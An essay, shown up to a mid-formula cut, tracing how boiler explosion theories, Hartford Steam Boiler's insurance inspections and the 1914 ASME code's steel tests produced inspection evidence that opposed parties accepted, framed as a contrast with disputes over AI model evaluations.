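# How the ASME boiler code turned gauge and test readings into agreed inspection evidence, and what AI inspection lacks

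## Steam boilers, why they exploded and who inspected them

The ASME boiler code is a set of rules for building steam boilers and setting the pressure at which each one may run. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a professional body founded in New York in 1880, issued the first edition in 1914 as *Rules for the Construction of Stationary Boilers and for Allowable Working Pressures*. Steam had by then powered American factories for decades, and boilers exploded often enough that many people needed to know which ones were safe. Factory owners wanted to keep running, boiler makers wanted to sell, and insurers wanted to avoid paying claims. Despite these competing interests, between 1866 and about 1920 these parties and state governments came to accept the same few readings and tests as proof that a boiler was fit to run.

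People who test artificial intelligence (AI) systems have no such agreement. A developer, a regulator and an outside evaluator can look at the same test result for a model and still disagree about whether it is safe to release. Boilers are a useful comparison because the parties there started out just as far apart, disagreeing even about why boilers explode.

### How a boiler works and how it fails

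A stationary boiler is fixed in place on land, in a mill or factory, unlike the boiler of a steamboat or locomotive. The common factory type was the horizontal fire-tube boiler. Its shell is a cylinder of iron or steel plate lying on its side, with a flat plate closing each end and a bundle of narrow tubes running through it from end to end. Water covers the tubes. A fire burns underneath, and the hot gases travel along the bottom of the shell and then back through the tubes to the chimney, heating the water from below and from within. Steam collects above the water and flows through a pipe to the engine.

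Boiler makers rolled sheets of plate into curves and riveted them together at the edges, in joints called seams. Engineers state the pressure inside a boiler as gauge pressure, the pressure above that of the surrounding atmosphere, in pounds per square inch (psi). *The True Harnessing of Steam*, ASME's short history of itself, gives the typical pressure for a boiler driving an engine as 30 psi in 1850 and 80 psi in 1890.

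Those pressures act on every square inch of the boiler, so they add up to large forces. In a shell 60 inches across at 100 psi, the steam pushes the upper and lower halves apart with 6,000 pounds of force on each inch of length, and the plate on each side has to hold 3,000 pounds of it. The steam also pushes the two ends apart with about 283,000 pounds, but the whole circumference shares that load, so each inch carries only 1,500 pounds. A seam running along the boiler therefore carries twice the load per inch of a seam running around it, and the rivet holes have already weakened the plate there by removing some of the metal.

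Water boils at 212°F in the open, but pressure raises the boiling point, and at 100 psi the water in a boiler stays liquid up to about 338°F. When the shell tears open, the pressure drops and the water is far too hot to stay liquid. Roughly an eighth of it flashes to steam, which at atmospheric pressure takes up some 1,600 times as much space as the water did. Edward Marten, chief engineer of a British company that inspected and insured boilers, explained in *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* (1872) that the first tear upsets the balance of strain in the plates, so it spreads, while the whole body of hot water gives off the steam that causes the destruction. He warned that everything after the first tear is an effect of the explosion, and that investigators kept mistaking effects for causes.

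Robert Thurston, ASME's first president, estimated the energy stored in boilers. Babcock & Wilcox's *Steam* (1889) reports his estimates that a cubic foot of water heated under 60 to 70 psi holds about as much energy as a pound of gunpowder, and that a 60-horsepower tubular boiler at 75 psi holds enough to throw itself more than a mile into the air. Babcock & Wilcox had a reason to print alarming numbers about ordinary boilers, because it sold a competing design that divided the water among many small tubes, but the estimates were Thurston's. The comparison with gunpowder helps explain why so many witnesses thought something other than steam was at work.

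Owners and inspectors had a few ways to keep watch on a boiler. A steam gauge showed the pressure inside on a dial. A safety valve opened by itself at a set pressure to let steam out. In a hydrostatic test, they filled the boiler with water and pumped it above its working pressure to see whether it held. For an internal examination, an inspector climbed into the cold, emptied boiler, looked at the plates and tapped them with a hammer, listening for defects.

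### The rival theories

One theory held that water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, which then detonated. In 1866 a jury in Leicester, England, returned a similar verdict on an explosion that Marten attributed to a shell weakened by its manhole. The idea was still in print in February 1883, when *Steam Boiler Explosions*, in the Cleveland shipping newspaper Marine Record, reprinted a letter about a mill boiler that lost its front end, flew through the building and across a road, and smashed a house. The letter writer could not believe that the boiler's 80 psi of steam had done this, blamed separated gases, and called boiler inspection a "humbug". The theory was chemically unsound because red-hot iron can take the oxygen out of steam but holds on to it, and the remaining hydrogen cannot explode without oxygen.

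Other people blamed a sudden burst of steam. In one version of this theory, steam left standing in a quiet boiler grew much hotter than the water beneath it, and when the engineer opened a valve, the disturbed water evaporated all at once. Boilers did often explode just as the engine restarted after a stop, which fitted the theory. Marten doubted that the effect could add enough pressure to cause an explosion unless the boiler was already close to its limit.

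People on the American rivers usually blamed boiler explosions on low water. They thought that if the level fell below the flues (the wide tubes that carried the fire's gases), the bare metal overheated, and the next water pumped in burst into steam on contact. In April 1852 the steamboat *Glencoe* blew up at St. Louis, and a dying assistant engineer told relatives that the first engineer had ignored warnings about low water and then let cold water in at the landing. When the *Redstone* exploded the same month, its captain also supposed the cause was low water, but nobody could confirm it because the engineer on watch was dead.

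Thomas Bakewell of Cincinnati thought people blamed low water from habit rather than evidence. His 1852 letter to the Franklin Institute's journal, *Explosion of the Steamer Redstone*, complained of the "prevailing idea, that boilers cannot burst with plenty of water." It argued that the *Redstone* exploded from excess steam because its engine had stuck while the fires kept burning. The letter also discussed the *Moselle*, which blew up at Cincinnati in 1838. Witnesses had been ready to swear that pieces of its boilers were red hot as they flew through the air. But the boilers had been joined over the fire with lead, which melts at about 621°F, well below red heat, and Bakewell and others had examined the joints and found them perfect. The water must therefore have stood at least three inches above the middle of the boilers.

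Unlike most of the evidence, the lead joints bore on the dispute whichever theory one held. Someone who believed in low water would ask about the water level and the engineer's conduct, and would learn little from the thickness of the plates. Someone who believed in gas had no use for any measurement of strength, and the 1883 letter writer even claimed that a thicker, stronger boiler only made the explosion worse. Until people agreed on the cause, no reading could settle a dispute. According to a life of the engineer William Fairbairn on Electric Scotland, jurors at British inquests were "often puzzled by these various theories". Coroners had no measurement that everyone would trust, so they took to calling in an independent engineer, often Fairbairn, to tell them what had happened.

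### What the Franklin Institute tested

In 1830 the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, began investigating why steam boilers exploded. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, the institute's committee was short of money and planned to send out questionnaires instead of running experiments, until Treasury Secretary Samuel Ingham read about the work in a newspaper and offered federal funds. Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor in his twenties at the University of Pennsylvania, drew up a list of experiments costing about $1,500. The federal government had never before paid for private research.

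Bache's group built two small boilers and fitted them with thermometers and water gauges. One was a glass cylinder 14 inches long with brass ends, and the other was iron, three feet long, and set in a brick furnace. The group then tested the theories more or less one at a time. A respected steam engineer had held that any water added to an overheated boiler turns explosively to steam. When the group added water, the pressure fell, and it fell further as they added more. To test the belief of western steamboat men that only a sudden jump in pressure could cause an explosion, the group gradually raised the pressure in a boiler in an abandoned quarry outside the city, and the boiler exploded.

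According to Joseph Henry's 1869 *Memoir of Alexander Dallas Bache*, the group concluded that the most frequent cause of explosions was gradual heating of the boiler beyond its power of resistance. The next was water falling too low and then meeting overheated metal. The experiments disproved the gas theory and the theory that spraying water through overheated steam could set off an explosion, but they did not rule out the second cause. The group also found that repeated heating and cooling weakened metal that no water touched, so low water could do harm in a less dramatic way. Henry wrote that nothing of more practical value had replaced these conclusions in thirty years, which may be generous because he was delivering a eulogy.

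French law required steamboat boilers to carry plugs of an alloy that would melt at a set temperature and give warning. One of the institute's smaller findings was that steam pressure could squeeze some of the ingredients out of the alloy, so that the plug no longer melted at the specified temperature. This matters a good deal for inspection because an owner could install the required plug in good faith and still have a faulty one. Bache proposed enclosing the alloy in a metal tube, which let the heat in and kept the pressure off.

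The institute reported on explosions in 1836 and on the strength of boiler metals in 1837, and recommended inspection, minimum standards and penalties. Its results gave later investigators a method, though they did not end the argument, as the Leicester verdict and the 1883 letter show. Marten followed the institute's example and collected every record he could find. By 1866 he had records of 1,046 explosions, which had killed 4,076 people. He could not assign a cause to 397 of the explosions. He assigned causes to the other 649 as follows.

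| Cause assigned by Marten | Explosions |
| --- | --- |
| Worn-out or corroded boiler, deteriorated plates or rivets | 145 |
| Excess pressure, often from a wedged or overweighted safety valve | 137 |
| Faulty construction, missing stays (internal braces), neglected repairs | 125 |
| Collapse of internal tubes, generally too weak | 119 |
| Shortage of water, or scale or bad setting that let plates overheat | 114 |
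| Outside causes such as lightning or fire | 9 |

Marten warned that many of the individual causes were probably wrong, and because his company sold inspections, he had an interest in finding causes that an inspector could catch. Even so, he attributed about 60 percent of the assigned cases to a boiler that was too weak and another fifth to too much pressure, and he had no heading for gas forming inside a boiler. Scientific American's *Boiler Explosions* (1869) mainly blamed carelessness after the boiler left its maker, such as a stuck valve, a bungled patch, or stays that someone removed during an alteration and never replaced. If that was right, approving a boiler when it was new would not be enough, and someone would have to keep inspecting it.

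### The steamboat laws

Congress legislated for steamboats first. The *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* of July 1838, passed after the *Moselle* disaster, required a boiler inspection every six months, but it required only the inspector's "opinion" that the boiler was sound and prescribed no test. Explosions continued, and seven of them killed more than 700 people in the eight months before Congress tried again, according to the encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852*. The amending act of August 1852 set numerical requirements. Inspectors had to test passenger steamers' boilers with water every year. They had to test high-pressure boilers at one and a half times the working pressure and rate each one against a standard boiler 42 inches across with quarter-inch plates, which could carry 110 psi. They also had to make sure there was a steam gauge, and they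 could put one safety valve out of the crew's reach. None of this applied to factory boilers on land. A correspondent of Scientific American asked for a system "similar to the steamboat law", but the first body to inspect land boilers on a large scale in the United States was a private insurer, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company (HSB).

Nobody seems to have kept an agreed count of boiler explosions in the United States. For 1880, Babcock & Wilcox counted 170, with 259 deaths, while ASME's history gives 159.

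### Four conditions for agreed evidence

The move from an inspector's opinion in 1838 to a test pressure in 1852 was a first step towards agreed inspection evidence, which here means a reading that parties with opposed interests accept. Such evidence requires a shared view of why boilers explode, since people are persuaded by a pressure reading only if they think pressure bursts boilers. It also depends on four other conditions.

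- The method is repeatable. A second inspector who takes the same steps on the same boiler should get the same result, or near enough that the difference does not matter.
- Someone can check the instrument. If an owner insists that the boiler's gauge reads high, the inspector can attach a test gauge, one of known accuracy, and compare the two. The French alloy plugs failed here, because they changed in service and looked the same.
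- A rule turns the reading into a decision. A dial at 112 psi means nothing until a written rule fixes how much that particular boiler may carry.
- Others recognise the inspector. A certificate is worth much less if the insurer, the buyer and the next state each send their own man to do the work again.

The 1852 act partly achieved all four for passenger steamers. For boilers on land, that took about another half century. The main dates are below.

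- 1866: HSB opens in Hartford, Connecticut, and begins to inspect the boilers it insures.
- 1880: Engineers and machine builders meet in New York and found ASME.
- 1905: A boiler explodes at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, on March 10 and kills 58 people.
- 1907–1908: Massachusetts sets up a Board of Boiler Rules and publishes its first rules.
- 1914: ASME's committee completes the first edition of the boiler code, which it formally submits in February 1915.
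- 1916: California reprints the code, with changes of its own, in its Tentative Boiler Safety Orders.
- 1919: State and city boiler inspectors form the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, so that one jurisdiction can accept another's inspections.

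## How Hartford Steam Boiler collected and used inspection findings

In 1854 a boiler about a month old exploded at Fales & Gray, a Hartford railway car factory, and killed about 20 people. According to Sturdevant, in *How A Deadly Factory Explosion In 1854 Fueled The Creation Of Hartford's First Hospital*, the boiler's operator had just come back from a midday meal and a few drinks, and a co-worker thought him careless. The factory had often run its previous boiler with lead weights hung from the safety valve to keep it shut. Connecticut did not require annual boiler inspections until about ten years later.

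In 1857 several young Hartford businessmen formed the Polytechnic Club to discuss science and everyday life, and they often discussed boiler explosions. Its members included Francis Pratt and Amos Whitney, who founded the machine-tool firm Pratt & Whitney, and Jeremiah Allen, later president of HSB. According to HSB's own history, the club reasoned that inspections would make boilers safer, and that insurance would give owners a reason to have their boilers inspected and guarantee that the inspection was good. The Civil War interrupted the club, but some of its members revived the plan and founded HSB on 30 June 1866.

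### Why an insurer would pay for inspections

The founders had English examples to study. After a disastrous explosion, engineers and mill owners met in Manchester in 1854, and the next year they formed what became the Manchester Steam Users' Association. It inspected members' boilers and advised them on saving fuel, but it paid nothing if a boiler exploded. Frank Fitch, writing for other insurers in 1916, suggested in *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* that this lack of coverage may have prompted the founding of the Vulcan company in 1859. Vulcan was the first to combine inspections with an insurance policy.

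HSB's first premiums show why it made sense to combine inspection with insurance. The company charged between 1 and 1½ percent of the sum insured per year, with a minimum of $30. Fitch gives the example of a plant with two boilers insured for $750 each and $2,500 of cover on the machinery and buildings. At 80 psi the owner paid 1 percent of the $4,000 total, or $40 a year, and at higher pressures the premium rose to as much as $60. At the $40 rate, one explosion that destroyed everything would use up a year's premiums from a hundred such plants, so inspecting the boilers cost little by comparison.

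Inspection was still the company's largest expense. By 1916 boiler insurers were spending about half of their premium income on it. Fitch recommended a formula that charged $25 per boiler for inspection and overheads, $2 per $1,000 of insurance, and 10 cents per $1,000 for each boiler, plus an allowance for the district. For the old two-boiler plant, the formula gives $50 for inspection and overheads and only $8.80 for the risk of an explosion, so a small owner was mostly buying an inspection service. For large policies, the charge for risk was greater than the charge for inspection and overheads, and by then some plants carried several hundred thousand dollars of cover.

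Owners had reason to take an HSB inspector's approval seriously, because passing a bad boiler could cost HSB a lot of money. His objections were easier to doubt, because the owner paid for the repairs he asked for while the insurer shared the benefit. HSB was also the only American boiler insurer until 1883, so an owner who thought it too strict had no other to try. By 1916 there were thirteen, and they may have been tempted to make cheaper, quicker inspections instead. Fitch warned that companies which saved on inspection risked a proportionally larger rise in losses. He gave no figures, but he was writing for people who set premiums and would have known if he was wrong.

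### One inspection, step by step

Hartford Steam Boiler (HSB) first inspected boilers before it insured them. In 1888 its agent persuaded A. & J. Groetzinger, a firm near Pittsburgh, to consider insuring its boilers, and they set the preliminary inspection for 8 July. The boilers exploded on the Friday before. The firm had not paid a premium or signed an application, but it sued HSB for $10,000, and the judge dismissed the case at once. HSB told the story in *The Locomotive*, its monthly magazine for boiler owners and engineers, and the same issue advertised policies issued "after a careful inspection of the boilers".

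The inspector examined the outside of the boiler and its fittings for leaks, cracks and corrosion. He checked the steam gauge against a test gauge and tried the safety valve, which sometimes would not move. Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance*, printed in April 1869, includes HSB's account of three valves that had stopped working. One had a badly bent spindle, and its owner had added more weight. Corrosion had fixed another in its seat. On the third, the lever's pivot had rusted solid and broke when the inspector lifted the lever.

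In the internal examination he looked for scale (the hard crust that minerals leave on the plates), loose sediment, corrosion and cracks. In one boiler that month his hammer went through a plate. HSB noted that state and city inspection laws then required only a hydrostatic test, which would not have revealed scale or thinning plates.

An owner could not always learn a boiler's condition from his own engineer. Scientific American's *The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company* (1871) quotes an inspector who found sediment eight inches deep at the back of a boiler, extending more than four feet forward, and so hard that he needed a hammer and chisel to break it up. The engineer said he had cleaned the boiler three days earlier, and objected to another examination. Sediment keeps water away from the plate, so the fire can burn the metal underneath. In the same report, inspectors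 found two engineers drunk on duty, and their employers discharged them.

The inspector then listed each defect by type and marked it as dangerous or not, though neither of these early reports defined "dangerous". He could also condemn the whole boiler as beyond repair. Inspectors condemned four boilers in February 1869, and the owners were replacing all of them.

Hartford Steam Boiler sent its findings to the boiler's owner in writing. One such report, to the City of Fort Worth, Texas, covered two boilers that Inspector T. P. Ware had examined on 11 October (Hartford Steam Boiler, 1907). Under "Internally", Ware reported no scale, corrosion or pitting, sound and taut bracing, seams with "no sign of distress", and clear openings to the outside fittings. Under "Externally", he reported no defects in the plates, no leaks, tight tube ends and appliances in working order. The company's manager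 in St. Louis sent the report eight days after the inspection.

The Fort Worth letter contains no measurements, such as plate thickness, gauge error or the pressure the boilers could carry. Another inspector could check each statement, such as whether a tube end leaked, but the city had to take Ware's word for how much corrosion would have been worth mentioning. His letter had value because his employer would have to pay if he was wrong.

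Finally, the company decided whether to insure the boiler and on what terms. It said in 1869 that it insured no boiler until the owner had put it in good repair, so an owner with a defective boiler could repair it, replace it or go without insurance. Policies limited the amount of cover, and until the early 1880s the premium depended on the allowed working pressure. Inspections continued while the policy ran. When a plate ruptured on an insured boiler in Providence in 1869, the Hartford office sent its inspector at once and the company paid for the repair.

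### What the counts showed

HSB published monthly totals of its inspectors' findings. In February 1869 the inspectors made 180 visits and saw 332 boilers. They carried out 261 external and 84 internal examinations and tested 18 boilers with water. They found 226 defects, including 14 faulty pressure gauges and 22 overloaded safety valves, and called 26 of the defects dangerous. The company then had about 2,500 boilers under its care.

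The inspectors saw 1,030 boilers in January 1871 and 9,204 in November 1889. The share they went inside also rose across these three months, from 25 percent in the first to 35 percent in the second and 39 percent in the third. For the whole of 1889 HSB reported 105,187 defects, 8,420 of them dangerous, and 478 condemned boilers. By then it had offices in fourteen cities, from Boston to San Francisco.

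Fitch reprinted *The Locomotive*'s full table for 1915, which has 23 types of defect. They fall into eight groups.

| Defects found in 1915 | All | Dangerous | Share dangerous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scale and sediment | 69,481 | 3,520 | 5% |
| Corrosion and grooving (narrow channels eaten into the plate) | 31,433 | 2,101 | 7% |
| Defective or leaking tubes | 25,826 | 8,158 | 32% |
| Plates, seams, rivets, braces and stays | 18,507 | 2,395 | 13% |
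| Pressure gauges faulty or missing | 7,998 | 1,090 | 14% |
| Safety valves overloaded or defective | 3,150 | 856 | 27% |
| Water gauges, blow-offs (pipes for flushing out sediment) and low water | 9,800 | 2,467 | 25% |
| Settings (the brickwork around the boiler) and other defects | 12,797 | 1,490 | 12% |
| Total | 178,992 | 22,077 | 12% |

Defects in pressure gauges and safety valves made up about 6 percent of all defects and 9 percent of the dangerous ones. In the two early monthly reports, their share of all defects was higher, about one in six. Owners may have started taking better care of their gauges and valves, perhaps because an inspector kept checking them. Inspectors may also have been finding more defects of other kinds, since they were going inside more boilers. The counts don't distinguish between these explanations.

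An inspector who saw a cracked seam only a few times a year might have to guess whether it was isolated or part of a pattern, and HSB's pooled counts could settle the question. According to totals quoted by Babcock & Wilcox, HSB's inspectors had found 522,873 defects by the start of 1888 and judged 18 percent of them dangerous. Among the 24,944 fractures at or near the seams, 45 percent were dangerous. Cracks at the seams were therefore about two and a half times as likely to be dangerous as defects in general, at least by the time inspectors found them, so an inspector would do well to spend much of his time inside a boiler on the seams. The tubes deserved similar attention, because in the 1915 table scale was the most common defect but defective tubes accounted for 30 percent of all the dangerous ones.

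The defect counts were also relevant to the old argument about why boilers explode. Babcock & Wilcox wrote in 1889 that the experience of boiler insurers in America and England had "fully established" that boilers explode because they are too weak for the pressure inside them. Defect counts alone can't establish this, because inspectors who look for cracks and corrosion will find them whatever makes boilers explode. But the insurers' business record was further evidence. They repaired or refused the weak boilers they found and stayed in business, which would have been hard if separated gases or sudden bursts of steam were destroying sound boilers.

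Insurers could also compare industries. Fitch reported that sawmill boilers exploded more often than those of street railways and power companies, partly because of poor care. But railway and power company boilers, whose loads rose and fell sharply during the day, cost insurers more than the average. No single inspector would have seen enough explosions to notice the difference between how often boilers failed and how much the failures cost.

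*The Locomotive* published technical findings as well as totals. In February 1890 it compared two rules for the strength of a flat, unbraced boiler head (the plate that closes the end). Samuel Nicholls, the foreman of an English boiler shop, had tested one such head, and it burst at 280 psi. A rule by the Scottish engineer William Rankine gave a bursting pressure of 43 psi for that head. Nicholls's own rule gave 270 psi, but he had worked it out from the same set of tests. *The Locomotive* warned against relying on his rule for heads of very different proportions. It advised builders to use domed heads instead of flat ones, and printed a table so that inspectors could check whether a dome was deep enough.

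### Where the counts fell short

Babcock & Wilcox also used HSB's totals to frighten people. HSB's inspectors had made 799,582 boiler inspections and found 93,022 dangerous defects, and Babcock & Wilcox concluded that more than one in nine boilers in common use was in a dangerous condition. This does not follow, because HSB inspected the same boilers repeatedly, so the number of inspections was far larger than the number of boilers. One boiler could also have several dangerous defects, and an owner could repair a defect soon after the inspector found it. Babcock & Wilcox implied that insured boilers were a fair average. They were probably better than average, because their owners had agreed to inspections and HSB had turned away the worst boilers, but this would make Babcock & Wilcox's estimate too low.

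The inspectors' classifications are harder to trust than their counts. In February 1869 they called 8 of 14 faulty pressure gauges dangerous, and in January 1871 only 6 of 54. The difference may partly reflect the small numbers and the varying size of the errors, which ranged from 15 pounds low to 8 pounds high in the 1871 report. But inspectors should all give an error of the same size the same label, and HSB did not publish how large an error had to be to count as dangerous. Practice seems to have become firmer later. In 1915 inspectors classed all 40 boilers they found without a pressure gauge as dangerous, whereas the early reports listed five such boilers and classed none as dangerous.

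HSB also made plain mistakes. It printed a total of 431 defects for January 1871, but the defects it listed by type add up to 591. Anyone could find this error by adding the figures, because HSB published the count for each type as well as the total.

HSB also had a commercial interest in publishing its findings. Its inspectors reported dangers that the company sold protection against, so the alarming monthly totals advertised its services. Allen was both its president and the editor of *The Locomotive*. In 1871 the company pointed out that none of the nine boilers that exploded in one month had been under its care. This was good publicity but weak evidence that its inspections worked, because HSB insured only a small part of the country's boilers and nobody knew how many there were altogether.

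Showing that inspection worked would have required comparing the explosion rates of insured and uninsured boilers, but HSB had no rates for land boilers. It did try to count all explosions. For 1889 it counted 180, with 304 deaths, but it relied largely on newspaper reports and admitted that many were vague. Steamboat inspectors could calculate rates because they knew how many vessels they supervised. *Revision of Boiler Laws of United States Steamboat Inspection Service* (Meier, 1903) gave 365 accidental deaths on 3,645 vessels for the ten years to 1878 and 213 deaths on 5,344 vessels for the next ten. Those deaths came from accidents of all kinds, and steamboats changed in other ways over the period, so the decline cannot all be credited to inspection.

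### The Hartford Standards

Inspectors who kept finding the same defects in old boilers could learn a good deal about how to build new ones. Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years* dates the company's own rules, the Hartford Standards, to 1888. HSB says they covered the design, manufacture and maintenance of boilers. An insurer could enforce such rules without a law, because an owner who wanted a policy had to satisfy its inspector.

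Boiler makers were organising at about the same time, and the American Boiler Manufacturers Association held its first convention in Pittsburgh on 16 April 1889. Its founders wanted a common standard for materials and workmanship. ControlTrends' *American Boiler Manufacturers Association Celebrates 125 Year Anniversary* (2013) quotes their plan to seek laws making it a crime to make, sell or use inferior materials. Makers who used good plate had a commercial reason for this as well as a humane one, because competitors could undercut them with poor plate and buyers could not see the difference.

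According to Brennan, the association adopted the Hartford Standards in 1889 under the name Uniform Steam Boiler Specifications. Colonel E. D. Meier, who was active in the association, wrote that it first adopted standards for materials only, which the trade called "A.B.M.A." after the association's initials. In 1897 Meier proposed a committee to write uniform specifications for whole boilers, and the convention in St. Louis adopted the result on 4 October 1898. His dates for the full specifications are probably right, because he was there and wrote only five years later. The most likely explanation is that the 1889 standards dealt mainly with plate quality and that Brennan gave them the name of the later document.

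Meier said little about what the material standards contained, but he complained that a federal bill of 1892 was "less precise and exacting" and did not require chemical tests of the metal. The association's standards presumably required such tests. Meier also said that engineers across the United States and in many foreign countries had accepted the standards.

The standards were still voluntary. The association could not bind makers who were not members or buyers who wanted something cheaper, and HSB could not bind owners who did not want insurance. Only the states could require every boiler to meet a standard and pass an inspection. The association's committees campaigned for inspection laws in various states in 1890, 1891, 1892, 1895 and 1896, often with the help of steam engineers' societies, but failed every time. Legislators thought such laws would be hard on the makers and buyers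 of portable boilers, which farmers used to drive machinery and drillers used at oil wells.

Meier found this especially frustrating because most explosions happened in the places that resisted inspection. From 1886 to 1896, 157 explosions were reported in cities and towns and 1,985, or 93 percent, in country districts, although the cities used far more steam power. Meier explained that "those needing the inspection most opposed it most violently". But inspection also cost more per boiler in the country, where an inspector had to travel further to see fewer boilers. Fitch made the same point about insurance, and a farmer with one small boiler would have felt that cost more than a mill owner with ten.

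Manufacturers could be just as hostile to rules that other people had written. Senator William Frye's bill of 1892 would have replaced the old steamboat boiler rules, which the association itself wanted to change. But the people who wrote its technical rules had worked in private, without consulting plate makers, boiler builders or shipowners. When the association discussed the bill with shipping representatives and federal inspectors in Buffalo, they found that some of its rules would have forced a large part of the shipping on the rivers, lakes and coasts out of service. All three groups asked Congress to defeat it. In 1903 the association asked Congress instead for an expert commission on which every interest would have a seat. The steamboat inspectors voted unanimously to support the proposal and a Senate committee approved the bill, but Congress ran out of time to act on it.

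## How steel tests set a boiler's allowed working pressure

Good and bad boiler plate look much the same, so buyers and insurers needed a test that could distinguish them and that sellers would accept. The 1914 code relied on a few tests at the steel mill, which ended with a number stamped into the plate. Years later, an inspector could use that number in a formula to calculate how much pressure the boiler could carry. The *Tentative Boiler Safety Orders* (1916) from the Industrial Accident Commission of the State of California reprint the code in full. The code committee adapted its plate specification from one by the American Society for Testing Materials, and manufacturers' associations approved the result in October 1914.

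### From the melt to the stamped plate

The code allowed two grades of plate steel, flange and firebox. Flange steel was the ordinary grade, and firebox steel had tighter limits on impurities. Any plate that held pressure and was exposed to the fire or its hot gases had to be firebox steel. This rule covered the shell plates over the fire in a horizontal fire-tube boiler.

As the mill poured each melt, it cast a small test ingot, analysed it for carbon, manganese, phosphorus and sulphur, and gave the buyer a copy of the results. Flange steel could contain up to 0.05 percent sulphur and firebox steel up to 0.04 percent. Stanley Institute's *Practical Railroading* (1913), a manual for locomotive engineers and mechanics, explains that phosphorus makes steel brittle when cold and sulphur makes it brittle when hot. Boiler makers shaped some plates cold and others at red heat, so either impurity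 could crack a plate during shaping.

The analysis covered a whole melt, but plates from the same melt could differ. Gas bubbles tended to collect at the top of an ingot, and if the mill did not cut off enough of that end, rolling flattened them into hidden layers inside the plate. The code therefore required a tension test, a cold-bend test and a quench-bend test on every plate as rolled. The mill cut a separate specimen for each test at the plate's full thickness.

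In the tension test, a machine gripped both ends of the specimen in wedges that tightened as the pull increased. Screws or a hydraulic cylinder pulled one end. Levers carried the pull from the other end to a beam like that of a platform scale, which the operator balanced by sliding a weight along it. The highest load the specimen carried, divided by the area of its cross-section, was its tensile strength. Flange steel had to have a tensile strength between 55,000 and 65,000 psi, and firebox steel between 55,000 and 63,000.

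A plate that broke at 70,000 psi failed the test, although it was stronger than the code required. Strong steel tends to be less ductile, and a boiler plate has to stretch a little where the load is uneven. The Stanley Institute warned that hard, unyielding metal was likely to break or start to crack. The code also required a specimen to stretch by a minimum percentage of an 8-inch length before it broke. That percentage was 1,500,000 divided by the tensile strength in psi, or about 27 percent for a 55,000 psi specimen and 23 percent for a 65,000 psi specimen.

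The operator also recorded the yield point, where the metal starts to stretch without taking more load. An engineer could find nearly the same point by measuring the specimen to a ten-thousandth of an inch as the load rose, but this was slow. The code used a quicker sign, the drop of the scale beam when the steel yielded and stopped holding the load. The yield point had to be at least half the tensile strength.

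Two honest operators could still get different results from the same plate. The Stanley Institute noted that a specimen with a short, narrow neck seems stronger than a straight one, because the thicker metal beside the neck helps it hold its shape. Rapid loading also tends to raise the reading. The manual expressed the hope that engineers would agree on a standard procedure, and the code partly standardized the test by fixing the specimen's shape. For rivet iron, the committee also limited the machine's speed to 1½ inches a minute. It set no such limit for plate steel, so a mill that wanted a higher reading could pull the specimen faster. The plate specification also had no rule for checking the testing machine.

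The bend tests needed no instrument. In the cold-bend test, the operator folded a strip flat on itself, or bent it around a pin if the plate was more than an inch thick, and the strip failed if the outside of the bend cracked. For the quench-bend test, he heated the strip to a light cherry red "as seen in the dark", at least 1,200°F, and plunged it into water at 80 to 90°F before bending it. This caught steel that hardened when it cooled quickly. Firebox steel also had to pass a test in which the operator notched a piece of the broken tension specimen in three places, snapped it at each notch and looked at the fresh surfaces, with a pocket lens if necessary. The plate failed if any single seam or cavity was longer than a quarter of an inch.

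The mill then stamped each shell plate with the mill's name, the grade, the melt or slab number and the minimum tensile strength. It did this in three places so that at least one stamp would be plainly visible on the finished boiler. The test specimens also carried the melt or slab number, so anyone could match a broken specimen to its plate.

Plates were stamped with the minimum strength in the permitted range, whatever their test results. A plate that broke at 62,000 psi got the same 55,000 psi stamp as one that barely passed. This left some plates' extra strength uncounted, but a small error in the testing machine or a slightly fast pull did not change the boiler's allowed working pressure. Such errors mattered only for plates near either limit of the range, where they could change whether the plate passed.

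### When the buyer and the mill disagreed

The mill tested its own steel and wanted to sell it, so a buyer had reason to doubt the results. The code let the buyer send an inspector, who had free entry to every part of the mill that concerned the buyer's order while the work lasted. The mill had to give him reasonable facilities at no charge. It also had to do the tests before shipping the plates, so the inspector could watch the testing machine's beam drop. He could not interfere unnecessarily with the mill's operations.

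The buyer could also have his own chemist analyse metal from the broken tension specimen of any plate, and the result had to meet the same limits as the mill's analysis. If it did not, he normally had five working days from receiving the samples to reject the plate. The code required samples from rejected material to be kept for two weeks after the test report, and within that time the mill could dispute the finding and claim a rehearing.

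The specification did not name anyone to conduct the rehearing, so the two sides presumably had to agree on a chemist, who could be given the same metal to analyse. The rehearing covered only the chemical analysis, probably because a second chemist can analyse the same drillings but a broken bar cannot be tested again. For the tension and bend tests, the buyer's main protection was having a representative present.

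If a specimen showed bad machining or developed flaws, the mill could discard it and use another from the same plate. This was a weakness in the rules, because a flaw in the specimen might well be a flaw in the plate, and the plate specification did not say who would decide whether to discard a specimen. The code was stricter about steel castings, requiring the manufacturer and the buyer to agree on the replacement.

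Cast iron needed a different approach because its strength depends heavily on how a founder pours and cools it. Thin and thick castings from the same ladle can differ in strength, as can bars from different moulds. The code therefore specified an "Arbitration Bar", a round bar 1¼ inches across and 15 inches long that founders everywhere had to cast in the same way. The instructions covered the dampness of the sand, the sieve it had to pass through, the drying of the mould and how cool the bar had to be before removal. The founder could brush the bar but not tumble it clean, because tumbling would have changed its hard outer skin.

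Founders cast two bars from the first iron of each heat and two from the last, with more for heats over twenty tons. The tester rested each bar on supports 12 inches apart and pressed down on the middle, taking 20 to 40 seconds to bend it by a tenth of an inch. Each bar had to bend at least that far before breaking, and for medium castings it had to carry at least 2,900 pounds. One bar of each pair had to pass. If the parties disagreed about the sulphur in the iron, they compared it with the standards of the American Foundrymen's Association, which were presumably samples of known composition.

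The Arbitration Bar gave a founder and a customer one measurement of the iron that neither could easily shift in his own favour. A good bar did not prove that the casting was sound, since a casting can crack as it cools even when the iron is good.

### From the stamp to the pressure

The code calculated the allowed working pressure by comparing two forces on each inch of the shell's length. Steam pulls on the plate at each side with a force equal to the pressure times the inside radius. An inch of plate resists with its tensile strength times its thickness, minus whatever the seam has lost. At the bursting pressure the two forces are equal, and the code divided that pressure by a margin for safety:

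P = (TS × t × E) ÷ (R × FS)

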